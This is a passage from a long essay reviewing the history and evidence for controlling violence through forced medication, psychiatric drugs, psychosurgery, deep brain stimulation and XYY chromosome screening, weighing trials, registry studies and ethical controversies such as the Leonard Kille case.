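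Soviet doctors in Dnipropetrovsk treated the dissident mathematician Leonid Plyushch with haloperidol and other drugs until the authorities let him emigrate in 1976. He later said that he had lost interest first in politics, then in science, and finally in his wife and children. If he had no psychosis to treat, the drugs could only slow him down and make him indifferent. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet abuse of psychiatry in 1977 by 90 votes to 88. The Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the association in 1983, when it was likely to be expelled.

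### Rogers v. Okin

American hospitals also forced antipsychotics on patients, though usually those with serious mental illness. In April 1975 seven current and former patients sued doctors at Boston State Hospital for medicating them and locking them in seclusion rooms against their will when there was no emergency. Synapse's *Should Mental Health Patients Have Right to Refuse Treatment?* (1978), a report from the trial, describes Donna Hunt, a 16-year-old with a mild intellectual disability. No doctor had diagnosed her with psychosis. She spent more than 2,000 hours in seclusion over 16 months, and her lawyers said that staff often medicated her as a punishment.

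The defence replied that these were some of the most disturbed patients in the state. Some had set themselves on fire or held knives to other patients' throats, and the wards had too few staff to offer much else. In 1973 a mental patient in Boston had killed a doctor.

Judge Joseph Tauro decided the case in *Rogers v. Okin* (1979), after 72 days of trial. The hospital argued that committed patients were by definition incompetent to make decisions about treatment. Tauro replied that Massachusetts law let these patients vote and sell their homes. He also rejected the hospital's definition of a "psychiatric emergency", which covered bizarre behaviour and extreme anxiety as well as assault. He described the drugs as "powerful enough to immobilize both body and mind", and ruled that staff could medicate a patient by force only if there would otherwise be a substantial likelihood of physical harm.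 If a patient really was incompetent, a court-appointed guardian could decide.

The doctors had predicted that a right to refuse would bring more violence and turn hospitals into warehouses. But Tauro had already imposed a temporary version of the rule in 1975, and one of the hospital's psychiatrists could name only 12 of 1,000 patients who had refused drugs for long over the next two years or so. None of the 12 had to move to a more secure institution. In one of the two units, only 3% to 5% of patients were ever violent. The side effects also gave patients a good reason to refuse. Surveys cited in the ruling found tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements of the face and body that can be permanent, in half or more of long-stay patients with schizophrenia.

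An appeals court later gave doctors more discretion in emergencies. In 1983 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that, except in an emergency, a judge must decide whether to medicate incompetent patients who refuse antipsychotics. Prisoners got less protection. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed a prison to medicate a dangerous, mentally ill prisoner by force if this was in his medical interest, and it let an internal panel decide instead of a judge.

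### People with psychosis

The best evidence that antipsychotics reduce violence comes from people with psychosis. In a pooled analysis of five schizophrenia trials with 403 patients, 2% of those on antipsychotics behaved aggressively, compared with 12% of those on placebo.

Clozapine seems to work best at reducing violence. In 2006 Menahem Krakowski and colleagues reported a double-blind trial of 110 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had assaulted people in hospital. Over 12 weeks, patients on clozapine committed fewer and less severe assaults than patients on haloperidol or olanzapine, a newer antipsychotic. The advantage did not seem to come from greater sedation or a larger improvement in psychosis. Clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients other drugs have not helped.

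Trials are usually too small and short to measure violent crime. *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime* (Fazel, Zetterqvist and colleagues, 2014) instead used Swedish national registers to follow 82,647 people who had received antipsychotics or mood stabilisers between 2006 and 2009. It compared each person's convictions while on medication with their convictions while off it, which rules out differences between people, such as genes or childhood, as an explanation. The rate of violent crime was 45% lower while people were on antipsychotics.

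This does not prove that the drugs caused the fall. A personal crisis may lead someone both to stop taking them and to commit a crime. People collecting prescriptions also see doctors and nurses more often, which could itself reduce violence. But if this contact fully explained the fall, SSRI antidepressants should show the same pattern, and they did not. Mood stabilisers such as lithium were associated with less violence only in people with bipolar disorder. The association with antipsychotics was stronger at higher doses, and was similar whether people were starting or stopping treatment. Together with the trials, this evidence makes it likely that antipsychotics prevent some violent crime by people with psychosis.

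A later study found big differences among individual drugs. Sariaslan, Leucht and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between individual antipsychotics and the risk of arrests and convictions*, followed 74,925 Swedes for up to eight years. Arrests for violence were 62% lower while people were on clozapine, but only 16% lower on quetiapine. For antipsychotics as a whole, the reduction was 47% in people with a psychotic disorder and 35% in people without one.

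The second figure is hard to explain if antipsychotics prevent violence only by treating psychosis. Some of these patients may have had unrecorded psychosis, and others may have been calmer because they were sedated, which an arrest register cannot show. Registers also omit most minor violence against relatives, nurses and care workers, and this violence is the main reason doctors give antipsychotics to many people without psychosis.

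### People with intellectual disabilities

Adults with intellectual disabilities may hit people because they are in pain, frustrated at not being understood, or upset by a change in routine. Doctors have treated this aggression with antipsychotics for decades on little evidence. The NACHBID trial, first published in *The Lancet* in 2008, tested the practice. *Neuroleptics in the treatment of aggressive challenging behaviour* (Tyrer, Oliver-Africano et al., 2009) gives the full account.

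The researchers recruited 86 aggressive adults without psychosis in England, Wales and Australia. They randomly assigned 29 to risperidone, 28 to haloperidol and 29 to placebo in a double-blind trial. Doctors could adjust the dose, which averaged 1 to 2 milligrams a day for risperidone and 2.5 to 3 for haloperidol. The main outcome was the change in score on the Modified Overt Aggression Scale after four weeks. The researchers also measured quality of life, side effects and the burden on carers for up to 26 weeks.

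Aggression fell sharply in all three groups, by 79% on placebo and by 57% on the two drugs combined. If the drugs and the placebo were equally effective, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 17, so the trial does not show that placebo is better. Tyrer and colleagues worded their conclusion as if it did. The groups did not differ importantly on the other measures at any point. Six months of care cost £16,336 on placebo, £17,626 on haloperidol and £18,954 on risperidone.

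Regression to the mean probably explains much of the improvement on placebo, since carers ask for help when things are at their worst. The extra attention may have helped too, and carers who expect a drug to work may respond more calmly.

Scahill, Aman and colleagues (2008), in *Beware of Over-Interpreting Negative Trials*, doubted that the participants should have been candidates for medication. Guidelines recommended antipsychotics only for people with documented, recurring aggression, after careful thought about alternatives, and it was not clear that these patients qualified. The critics had reason to believe risperidone could work. All five had worked on a 2002 trial of 101 autistic children with severe tantrums, aggression or self-injury, in which irritability scores fell by 57% on risperidone and 14% on placebo.

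There are other reasons for caution. The researchers wanted 124 patients but recruited only 86, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They excluded anyone detained under mental health law and anyone who had taken antipsychotic tablets in the previous week, which probably kept out some of the most dangerous patients. Three doctors recruited almost half of the participants.

Still, if many participants did not need medication, that also reflects badly on ordinary practice, because their own doctors had put them forward for it. The trial shows that a doctor who prescribes a low dose after a bad few weeks will probably see an improvement that would have happened anyway. It can't show that antipsychotics never help a person with an intellectual disability who is persistently violent.

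In 2016 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, launched a programme called STOMP to stop the overmedication of people with learning disabilities (the British term for intellectual disabilities) or autism. According to Learning Disability Today, a Public Health England report had suggested that 30,000 to 35,000 of them were taking antipsychotics, antidepressants or both without an appropriate reason.

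Prescribing has fallen only slowly since then. According to NHS England's *Health and Care of People with Learning Disabilities*, doctors prescribed antipsychotics to 13.8% of people with a learning disability in 2024–25, compared with 0.9% of other patients. Hatton (2026), in *The Health and Care of People with Learning Disabilities dataset*, gives a figure of 15.5% for people with a learning disability in 2017–18. Among those without a diagnosis of severe mental illness, 8.2% were on antipsychotics, down from 9.3% in 2020–21. The 8.2% may understate the problem, because Hatton suspects that doctors give some people a diagnosis to justify the drug.

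Some doctors may also have switched patients to other drugs. The share of people with learning disabilities on antidepressants rose from 21.7% to 22.4% in two years, and Hatton warns that this could cancel out the gains. Diagnoses of depression have risen too, so part of the increase may be proper treatment. The figures cover only about 55% of patients in England, and no new ones will come out this December. NHS England plans to publish the first report from a more complete data set in summer 2027, but Hatton says readers will no longer be able to directly compare people with and without a learning disability.

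### People with dementia

People with dementia often become agitated, and some hit or bite the people who wash and dress them. A 2021 Cochrane review by Viktoria Mühlbauer and colleagues found that newer antipsychotics reduced their agitation slightly more than placebo and made almost no difference to psychosis.

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease, the first drug it had licensed for that use. In one of the main trials, with 345 patients, agitation scores fell by 22.6 points on the drug and 17.3 points on placebo over 12 weeks. The scale runs from 29 to 203 and counts pacing and repeated questions as well as hitting. A drug could therefore lower scores by making patients less tiring to look after, without preventing many assaults.

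These drugs also kill some patients. In 2005 the FDA examined 17 trials of newer antipsychotics in people with dementia. Over a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6% on placebo. The agency required its strongest warning on the packaging, and in 2008 it extended the warning to older antipsychotics. A British trial published in 2009 took 165 people with Alzheimer's disease who were already on antipsychotics and randomly assigned them to continue or switch to placebo. Two years later, an estimated 46% of those assigned to continue were alive, compared with 71% of those assigned to placebo.

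In 2024 Pearl Mok and colleagues published a study of about 174,000 people with dementia in England. In the first three months of treatment, 4.5% of those on antipsychotics developed pneumonia, compared with 1.5% of similar people not taking them. Strokes, fractures, blood clots and kidney injury were also more common. Some of these patients may already have been falling ill when they became agitated, so the study may overstate the drugs' danger. But the trials had also found extra deaths, and drowsy people who have trouble swallowing are more likely to inhale food and develop pneumonia.

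For most people with dementia, the main effect of antipsychotics is to quieten them, and the drugs carry a serious risk. Short-term use can still be reasonable if someone is violent or terrified and nothing else has worked. In 2009 the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated in a report for the British government that about 180,000 people with dementia were taking antipsychotics each year. He thought that at most 36,000 of them benefited, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 extra deaths.

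### Impulsive people without psychosis

Some drugs that might reduce violence work without sedating people. Most drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are stimulants, which help people concentrate and stop to think. *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared Swedes who started medication within three months of an ADHD diagnosis with those who did not, adjusting for their health, education and past convictions. Over two years, the treated group's rate of first convictions was 13% lower, and its rate of repeated convictions was 25% lower.

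These figures cover every kind of crime, so they don't show how much violence the drugs prevented. The benefit may also depend on who takes the drugs. *Increased Prescribing of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication and Real-World Outcomes Over Time* (Li, Coghill and colleagues, 2025) found that people's crime rates were 27% lower during periods on medication in 2006–10 but only 16% lower in 2016–20, after prescribing had increased several times over. Li and colleagues suspect that doctors were treating milder cases by then. But when they matched later patients to earlier ones by age and sex, it was no longer clear that the reduction in crime had shrunk.

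Researchers have also tried SSRIs, because impulsive and aggressive people tend to show signs of low serotonin activity. In an Australian pilot study with no comparison group, *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders*, 34 men started taking the SSRI sertraline and 20 finished three months of treatment. Their scores for assault fell by 51% and for anger by 63%.

The full trial, ReINVEST, gave a very different result. Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, recruited highly impulsive men in New South Wales with at least two violent convictions. All took sertraline for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 630 of them to continue or switch to placebo, without telling them which. Within a year, 22.6% of the men on sertraline and 22.5% of the men on placebo had committed another violent offence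 that led to a conviction. Anger and impulsivity scores improved greatly, as they had in the pilot, but they improved just as much on placebo.

The trial does not rule out a benefit, because only about a quarter of the men were still taking their tablets regularly after a year. Butler and colleagues had planned for almost everyone to take them, and had designed the trial to detect a large drop in offending, from 33% to 21%.

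The results for domestic violence offences looked more promising. Within a year, 19.1% of the men on sertraline had committed one, compared with 24.8% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. After two years the figures were 28.2% and 35.7%, a difference harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Domestic violence is often reactive, so a drug that steadies emotions might reduce it more than other violence. But only about half of these offences were violent, and the rest included breaches of protection orders and damage to property. Since violent offending overall was no lower on sertraline, the drug may mainly have reduced the less violent offences.

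Several of the researchers made a much stronger case to the public. In *Common antidepressant could help tackle domestic violence, study suggests*, Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues called the approach a "proven intervention" and described the one-year reduction in domestic violence as significant, although their paper had not. They also credited the drug with improving the men's moods during the first four weeks, when all the men were taking it and there was no comparison group.

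The men may have benefited more from the trial staff's support than from the tablets. Nurses phoned them every week, and they could call a crisis line at any hour and get help with housing, courts and other services. Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, compared the placebo group with men who had started the first four weeks but left before random assignment. The men on placebo committed fewer violent and domestic violence offences over the next two years, even after the researchers adjusted for criminal and psychiatric histories. But about half of the men who left had lost contact with the researchers, and 12 had left for reasons connected with an offence. The men who left may have been more likely to offend whatever support they received.

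## Brain surgery aimed at rage

Surgeons had a new operation for people who stayed violent on every drug their doctors tried. The surgeons hoped that destroying a pea-sized piece of brain tissue in the right place would stop the rages without causing the apathy that followed lobotomy.

### How surgeons reached the target

A stereotactic frame, fixed to the skull, gives every point inside the head three coordinates so that a surgeon can reach a small spot deep in the brain. Victor Horsley and Robert Clarke built the first one for animal experiments. In the 1940s Ernest Spiegel and Henry Wycis made one for people and used it to destroy part of the thalamus in agitated and psychotic patients, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*.

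Because the amygdala did not show on X-rays, the surgeon located it by measuring from the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, which did show once he had put air or dye into them. In Madras (now Chennai), V. Balasubramaniam and B. Ramamurthi aimed 4 millimetres in front of the part of the ventricle that runs into the temporal lobe, and 22 millimetres from the midline. The surgeon drilled a small hole, slid a probe along the calculated path and destroyed the tissue around its tip. Narabayashi injected less than a millilitre of oil and wax, which left a lesion 8 to 10 millimetres across. An American team froze the tissue at −120°C, and others heated it with an electric current.

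Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues list these methods in their 2024 review and report that the Madras lesions ranged from 200 to 1,800 cubic millimetres, so one patient could lose nine times as much tissue as another in supposedly the same operation. Surgeons who measured from a landmark were also assuming a brain of ordinary shape, but encephalitis or a difficult birth had damaged many of these patients' brains.

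The argument for amygdalotomy was that the amygdala helps people recognise threats, so a patient without it should find fewer things provoking. Keiji Sano in Tokyo chose a target further along the same path, the back of the hypothalamus, which helps raise the heart rate and blood pressure when the body gets ready to fight. Sano believed that this "ergotropic" (energy-spending) system was overactive in violent patients, and that a small lesion would restore the balance. Both operations were therefore aimed at reactive aggression. Before making the lesion, Sano stimulated the spot and checked that the patient's blood pressure rose and pupils widened. Surgeons still call the target Sano's triangle, although *The Network Systems Underlying Emotions* points out that it has no clear boundaries.

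Experiments on monkeys gave some warning of the risks. *Kille Case Chronology* (Chorover, 2013) describes how Arthur Kling and colleagues removed the amygdala from monkeys and returned them to their troops. The monkeys consistently died, from starvation, isolation or violence. Stephan Chorover, an MIT psychologist and a leading critic of brain surgery for rage, thought this left almost no reasonable grounds for believing that such operations could safely tame people. That goes rather far, since patients, unlike monkeys, have carers. But the experiments do suggest that an animal that seems tame in a cage may be unable to cope with others of its kind.

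### Japan and India

Narabayashi's first 60 patients were between 5 and 35 years old. Thirty-nine had epilepsy and 11 had an intellectual disability, while only one had a diagnosis of psychopathy. He operated on just one side of the brain in 39 of the 60 patients, which may have protected them from the full set of symptoms that Klüver and Bucy saw in monkeys. The only side effect he reported was slight hypersexuality in one patient, which lasted a few days. Children under 14 had the best results.

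Surgeons at first offered amygdalotomy to aggressive patients who also had epilepsy or abnormal brain recordings. Later they offered it to people whose aggression was "intractable", according to *Deep brain stimulation of the basolateral amygdala*. Seizures that start in the amygdala are some evidence that it is diseased, but for patients selected only for intractable aggression, the behaviour itself was often the only evidence.

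Balasubramaniam and Ramamurthi called their work "sedative neurosurgery". In one series of 100 patients, 43 had epilepsy and 37 had had encephalitis. The surgeons operated for assault, self-injury and destructiveness, but also for hyperactivity, wandering and "hyperoral tendency" (putting things in the mouth). Klüver and Bucy had produced that last symptom in monkeys by removing the temporal lobes, so destroying part of the same region seems an odd way to treat it.

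If amygdalotomy failed, the Madras surgeons operated on the hypothalamus. Balasubramaniam, Kanaka and colleagues recommended this order in *Stereotaxic hypothalamotomy* (1973) and wrote that the second operation "does not cause any morbidity". It would be surprising if an operation this deep in the brain never harmed anyone, and they may not have looked carefully for harm.

According to the National Research Council's *Psychosurgical Treatment of Violent Offenders* (1994), most of the more than 600 people in Ramamurthi's later report were under 15, as were many of Sano's patients. Few of them can have had much say in the decision to operate. Their age also makes the results harder to interpret, because a hyperactive child may calm down over several years without surgery.

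Sano's group claimed that 95% of patients improved, a figure that *Effectiveness of deep brain stimulation on refractory aggression in pediatric patients* repeats. Mofatteh, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*, put the number of patients at 51 but describe the treatment as stimulation, although Sano made permanent lesions.

### Brain disease and the riots

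In July 1967 a riot in Detroit killed 43 people, and the police arrested more than 7,000. That September Vernon Mark, Frank Ervin and William Sweet, the head of neurosurgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called "Role of Brain Disease in Riots and Urban Violence". They asked why, if slum conditions alone caused the violence, only a small number of the millions of people in slums had rioted, and even fewer had committed arson, sniping or assault. They suspected brain dysfunction in the violent minority and called for research to find and treat people with "low violence thresholds" before they did more harm.

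Poverty alone cannot explain why one man throws a firebomb and his neighbour stays at home, but differences in age, politics, friends or experience of the police might, as might whether each man happened to be outside that night. Brain disease cannot easily explain the timing of the riot, since it did not suddenly become more common in Detroit that July. At most, it could help explain why a few rioters were more violent than the rest.

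Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist who led the campaign against psychosurgery, read the letter as an attempt to turn a political conflict into a disease (*Psychosurgery for Political Purposes*, 1975). Science for the People's *Violence Center* likewise alleged a plan to weaken dissent by labelling it mental illness. The surgeons had not quite proposed that, since they conceded that poverty and bad housing played a major role in riots. In 1968 Mark and Ervin asked whether some of the police who had killed or injured people might have unusual brains too. Ervin later complained that many people had misinterpreted the letter. Still, the three wrote about riots when they had operated on very few people and had no evidence about the brains of rioters.

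Mark and Ervin set out the full theory in their 1970 book *Violence and the Brain*. They argued that everyone has a threshold for violent action, which depends on the state of the brain and the experiences stored there. Disease can lower the threshold, and perhaps a bad environment can too. They thought many people arrested for violence probably had poor impulse control because their brains did not work properly, so they favoured drugs or surgery over rehabilitation.

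Nepom's *Books Violence and the Brain* (1970) reviewed the book favourably in Harvard's student newspaper. He found the evidence compelling and thought the study of crime desperately lacked this approach. His example was Charles Whitman, who shot dozens of people from a tower in Texas in 1966 and turned out to have a brain tumour. But the experts who investigated the case for the state's governor could not establish whether the tumour had caused the shooting.

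Epilepsy was the best candidate for a brain disease that causes violence, but the evidence was limited. The National Academies reported in 1994 that some studies linked temporal lobe epilepsy to violence, but that violence during a seizure was extremely rare. Nobody knew whether the limbic system was abnormal in violent criminals whom doctors had not selected for suspected brain disease. Mark and Ervin saw mostly patients whom other doctors had referred to them because they suspected brain disease, so they could not tell how common it was among violent people.

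Sweet nevertheless hoped in his foreword that the research would help to "combat the violence-triggering mechanisms in the brains of the non-diseased". The promise of wider use attracted money. The National Institute of Mental Health at first refused to fund the group, but gave it a $500,000 contract after politicians pressed it to, and the Justice Department added a $188,000 grant. Two of the four patients in the surgeons' book had not had epilepsy. By 1974, however, the surgeons said they would treat only violent people with temporal lobe epilepsy and called their remarks on riots and healthy brains an error, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mindbending Controversy*.

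### Thomas R. and Julia S.

Much of the argument over the Boston operations was about one man, whom the book called Thomas R. He was Leonard Kille, an engineer who held several patents from his work on Polaroid cameras. In 1966 his psychiatrist, who suspected a brain disorder, sent him to Ervin. Mark and Ervin described him as a brilliant man who attacked his wife and chased, and sometimes assaulted, drivers who cut him off. They put electrodes into both his amygdalas, spent months recording and stimulating, and then destroyed tissue by passing high-frequency current through the same electrodes.

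Even by Mark and Ervin's own account, the way they obtained his consent was troubling. He first agreed to the lesions while the electrodes were stimulating his brain, which gave him "a feeling like Demerol", an opioid painkiller. When they raised the subject again without the stimulation, he was wild and unmanageable, though he later agreed again. They wrote in their book that he had not had a rage in the four years since the operation, but still had occasional seizures and periods of confusion.

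Breggin traced Kille to his mother's house in California and gave a very different account. The medical association's journal had reported in 1967 that Kille was free of incidents seven months after treatment. According to hospital records Breggin cites, the last operation had been only four months earlier. By then, he says, Kille was psychotic and partly blind, had memory problems, and was terrified of another operation.

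Chorover writes that police found Kille wandering in a car park and took him to a hospital. Doctors there diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, largely because he said, correctly, that surgeons in Boston had put electrodes in his brain and burned parts of it. In 1968 a veterans' hospital declared him totally disabled, and in 1971 a court found him incompetent. His mother sued Mark and Ervin, but after a six-week trial in 1978 the court found no malpractice. Kille spent most of his remaining years in mental hospitals.

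Faria, who defends the surgeons, writes that Kille's amygdala was only stimulated, not destroyed. That is probably wrong, since the journal's 1967 report mentions "electro-lesions". Faria's claim that Kille was already in serious trouble has better support. Kille's wife had obtained a restraining order in 1961, and he had been in a psychiatric ward shortly before he met Ervin. Chorover replies that much of the trouble was in the marriage. Kille was jealous of their lodger, whom his wife later married.

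Nobody can prove what would have happened to Kille without surgery. But he had held skilled jobs until early 1966 and seems never to have held one again, which is hard to reconcile with the success the surgeons claimed. The verdict does not settle whether the surgery harmed him, because a doctor can meet the legal standard of care and still leave a patient much worse off.

Accounts of Julia S., the young woman with epilepsy, also conflict. The surgeons reported that two years after her amygdalotomy she was still psychotic but no longer had rage attacks, lived at home, sang in a choir and had passed her high school equivalency exams. A nurse who knew her before and after the operation told The Harvard Crimson that she had stopped playing the guitar, lost interest in long conversations and become suicidal. Both accounts could be true, perhaps of different periods.

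The neurologist Ernst Rodin visited Boston in 1972 while preparing a Detroit experiment that later led to a court case. He hoped to do similar work, so he had no obvious reason to be hostile. According to Breggin, Rodin found no evidence for the book's claims about any of its four patients and reported that all of them needed long-term custodial care.

### Results of the lesions

Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues found 11 case series and three case reports on patients who were treated only in the amygdala and followed for at least six months. All but one of the 1,033 patients had an amygdalotomy. Behaviour improved in about 70% and got worse in fewer than 1%. About 30% of the patients had seizures, which improved in 40% of that group.

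The reviewers rated most of the studies as good or fair, but their checklist was designed for case series, so a study could score well without a comparison group. Few of the surgeons used a standard scale, and several invented their own. The reports by Sano and Ramamurthi were no better controlled, as the National Research Council had noted in 1994.

One of the more careful reports was *Stereotactic amygdaloidotomy for aggressive behaviour*, which the psychiatrist Leslie Kiloh and colleagues published in Australia in 1974. Nine of their 18 patients were better after a year, and seven (39%) stayed better for two to six years. Patients with epilepsy tended to do better and those with intellectual disabilities worse, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

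Kiloh and colleagues also found more harm than most. Of the 13 patients without epilepsy, four had convulsions after the operation, and one of them had lasting weakness on one side of the body. In a Scottish series of 18, one patient had similar weakness and two had trouble recognising faces. So six or seven of the 36 patients in these two series had a complication. Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues put the overall rate below 1%. That is probably far too low, because several reports, including the one on 100 Madras patients, included no information about harm.

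Amygdalotomy probably calmed some patients. After operations in the 1990s, two patients showed less bodily arousal under stress, as the theory predicted. But nobody knows how many of the 70% would have improved anyway, and Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues conclude that doctors cannot yet recommend the operation. Some surgeons still perform it. González and colleagues describe renewed interest in destroying the amygdala on one side of the brain in extreme cases, and a 2019 report covered 12 patients with surgical lesions in both the amygdala and the hypothalamus.

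### Deep brain stimulation

In 1987 surgeons treated a patient's tremor by stimulating the thalamus. Rapid electrical pulses had much the same effect as a lesion, but the effect was reversible. A team in Milan began using the method for aggression in 2002, targeting roughly the area where Sano had made his lesions. The surgeon usually puts an electrode into each side of the hypothalamus and connects both to a pulse generator under the skin.

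Many of the patients injure themselves as well as other people, and carers may have to use belts, gloves and helmets to prevent serious wounds. Even an uncertain treatment can be worth trying for a family in that position.

The largest analysis, a 2023 study by Gouveia and colleagues, covered 33 patients with an intellectual disability, which was severe in 82% of them. The patients improved by an average of 75% in their carers' ratings, though nine improved by 100% and two by only 2%. The 11 patients under 18 improved by an average of 93% and the adults by 66%, and the researchers suggested that age helps predict who will benefit.

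The individual results allow another explanation. Ten of the 11 children had the same model of electrode. Nine adults also had that model, and they too improved by an average of 93%, while the other 13 adults improved by only 48%. Hospitals tend to stick with one model, so the difference may come from the hospital, including how it chose and rated patients, rather than from age. There are too few patients to be sure, but doctors should hesitate to conclude that they should operate earlier.

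Benedetti‐Isaac, Camargo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation may be a viable option*, followed 12 Colombian patients with severe intellectual disabilities, whose average age was 15. They measured aggression on a version of the Overt Aggression Scale that ran from 4 to 20. The average score fell from 18.4 before surgery to 8.9 after six months and 4.6 after 18 months, close to no aggression at all. The researchers reported no surgical complications.

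These results are striking, but the people who rated the patients knew about the surgery, and the study had no comparison group. One of the clinics where the operations took place helped fund the study. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The averages imply a fall of 13.9 points, but the table of comparisons gives 12.9, and its statistics appear to come from 14 patients rather than 12. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result, but it is worrying in a study of this size.

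Mofatteh and colleagues counted 100 people who had received hypothalamic stimulation for aggression. The true number is probably lower, because their total includes both the 33 patients of Gouveia and colleagues and earlier reports on some of those same patients. Their review also covered headache and other conditions, and most of the studies in it reported complications, mainly at higher voltages. Benedetti‐Isaac and colleagues mention a patient in an earlier report who died of bleeding in the brain three days after surgery.

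Hypothalamic stimulation can be tested blind. Mofatteh and colleagues list a French trial in which 11 people with severe cluster headaches received real or sham stimulation without knowing which. Real stimulation did no better than sham during the blinded month, although about half of the patients improved over the following year, when everyone knew the current was on. The blinded phase may have been too short, and results for headaches may not apply to aggression, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about unblinded aggression studies. Switching off a stimulator that seems to work could expose a patient to serious injury, so the best time for a blinded test is probably just after surgery, before anyone has come to rely on the device.

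Doctors now choose patients more carefully than the Madras surgeons did. Benedetti‐Isaac and colleagues required at least three years of failed treatment with two antipsychotics, a mood stabiliser and a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative), as well as failed behavioural therapy. Specialists from several fields and an ethics committee then had to approve each operation. But doctors still disagree about which part of the brain to target, and the 2024 review of stimulation in children lists half a dozen other targets, including the nucleus accumbens and the thalamus.

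Most of these patients cannot consent to surgery, so parents or guardians usually decide for them, and the same people often supply the ratings afterwards. They may know the patient better than anyone, but they are also often the people he has been hitting, and they gain a great deal if he becomes quiet. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* warns that targets for this kind of surgery overlap with the brain networks people use to understand each other, so an operation might change a patient's empathy or sense of who he is. A patient who cannot speak could not report such a change, and aggression scales do not measure it.

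## Finding violent people in advance

Surgeons had mostly operated on people who were already violent, but in their 1967 letter Mark, Sweet and Ervin wanted to find violent people before they did any harm. By then some geneticists suspected that a blood test could identify such people. In 1972 a Los Angeles psychiatrist proposed a research centre on preventing violence.

### The extra Y chromosome

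Most men have one X and one Y chromosome. About one in 1,000 has a second Y, usually because of an error when his father's sperm formed. The extra Y was a single defect that a technician could see under a microscope. Men rarely pass it on, so it did not fit the old theory of degenerate families.

In 1965 the geneticist Patricia Jacobs and colleagues reported on 197 men with intellectual disabilities at Carstairs, a high-security hospital in Scotland. The hospital considered the men dangerous, violent or criminal. Seven (3.6%) had an extra Y chromosome, around 35 times the rate later surveys found in newborn boys. The team put "aggressive behaviour" in their paper's title, but said they could not tell whether these men were there because of aggression, low intelligence or both.

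The survey found that XYY men were much more common at Carstairs than elsewhere, but it covered only men who were already locked up, so it could not show how XYY men usually behave. Scotland had roughly 1.7 million adult men at the time, so about 1,700 should have had an extra Y. More than 99% of them were not at Carstairs, and hardly any can have known about the chromosome.

Even inside the hospital, the XYY men did not stand out for violence. In 1967 William Price and Peter Whatmore compared nine of them with 18 other patients. Crimes against people made up about 9% of the XYY men's convictions, compared with 22% for the other patients.

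In April 1968 American newspapers wrongly reported that Richard Speck, who had murdered eight student nurses in Chicago, had an extra Y chromosome. A geneticist had tested him and found that he did not, but the story helped make the "criminal chromosome" famous. Lawyers for accused murderers in Paris and Melbourne raised the extra Y in court the same year.

Also in 1968, the psychiatrist Stanley Walzer and the geneticist Park Gerald began testing newborn boys at a Boston maternity hospital. They planned to follow those with an extra X or Y chromosome through childhood. Starting at birth avoided the mistake of studying only prisoners and patients, but the researchers told the parents what they had found. A mother who has read about the "criminal chromosome" may see her son's tantrums as symptoms and treat him differently, which could change the behaviour under study.

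Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard Medical School and Jonathan King of MIT led a campaign against the study in 1974. Besides the effect on parents, they objected that the hospital had asked women for consent when they were about to give birth, and that doctors had no treatment to offer. Walzer thought it would be wrong to hide the result from parents, and that early help with speech and learning could benefit the boys. Harvard's medical faculty voted 199 to 35 to let the study continue. Walzer stopped screening newborns in 1975 anyway, saying that people had threatened his family, but kept following the boys he had already found.

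The best evidence came from Denmark a year later. Witkin, Mednick and colleagues (1976), in *Criminality in XYY and XXY men*, started with all the men born in Copenhagen between 1944 and 1947. Because XYY men tend to be tall, they selected the tallest 4,591 and tested the chromosomes of 4,139 of them. Twelve had an extra Y and 16 had an extra X. Five of the 12 XYY men (42%) had a criminal conviction, compared with three of the 16 XXY men (19%) and 9.3% of men with the usual chromosomes. If an extra Y made no difference, five or more of the 12 would have convictions by chance only about one time in 300.

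The extra Y is therefore probably associated with more convictions, but these were mostly for property crime. Only one of the 12 XYY men had been convicted of violence against a person, and the attack was not severe. About 2% of the men with the usual chromosomes had such a conviction. At that rate, a group of 12 would include at least one violent offender about one time in five, so this result is not evidence that XYY men are unusually violent. The XYY men also did worse on the army's intelligence test, as convicted men generally did. Witkin and colleagues suggested that low intelligence might account for some of the extra convictions, perhaps because less able offenders are easier to catch.

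Twelve men are too few to rule out a modest increase in violence. For *Aggression and the XYY Personality* (1983), Theilgaard gave the XYY and XXY men a two-hour interview and four psychological tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test. *Sex Chromosome Anomalies, Hormones, and Aggressivity* (Schiavi, Theilgaard and colleagues, 1984) reports a double-blind study that compared them with other men and also used social records. Neither study found that XYY men were particularly aggressive, but both drew on the same small group from Copenhagen, and inkblot tests are a poor way to predict physical violence.

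Screening would have achieved very little even if every XYY man had been a criminal. About 100 in every 100,000 boys have an extra Y chromosome. At the Danish rates, about 42 of these 100 would eventually be convicted of a crime, as would some 9,300 of the other boys. A flawless test for the chromosome would therefore miss more than 99% of future offenders, and most of the boys it identified would never be convicted.

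### The Los Angeles centre

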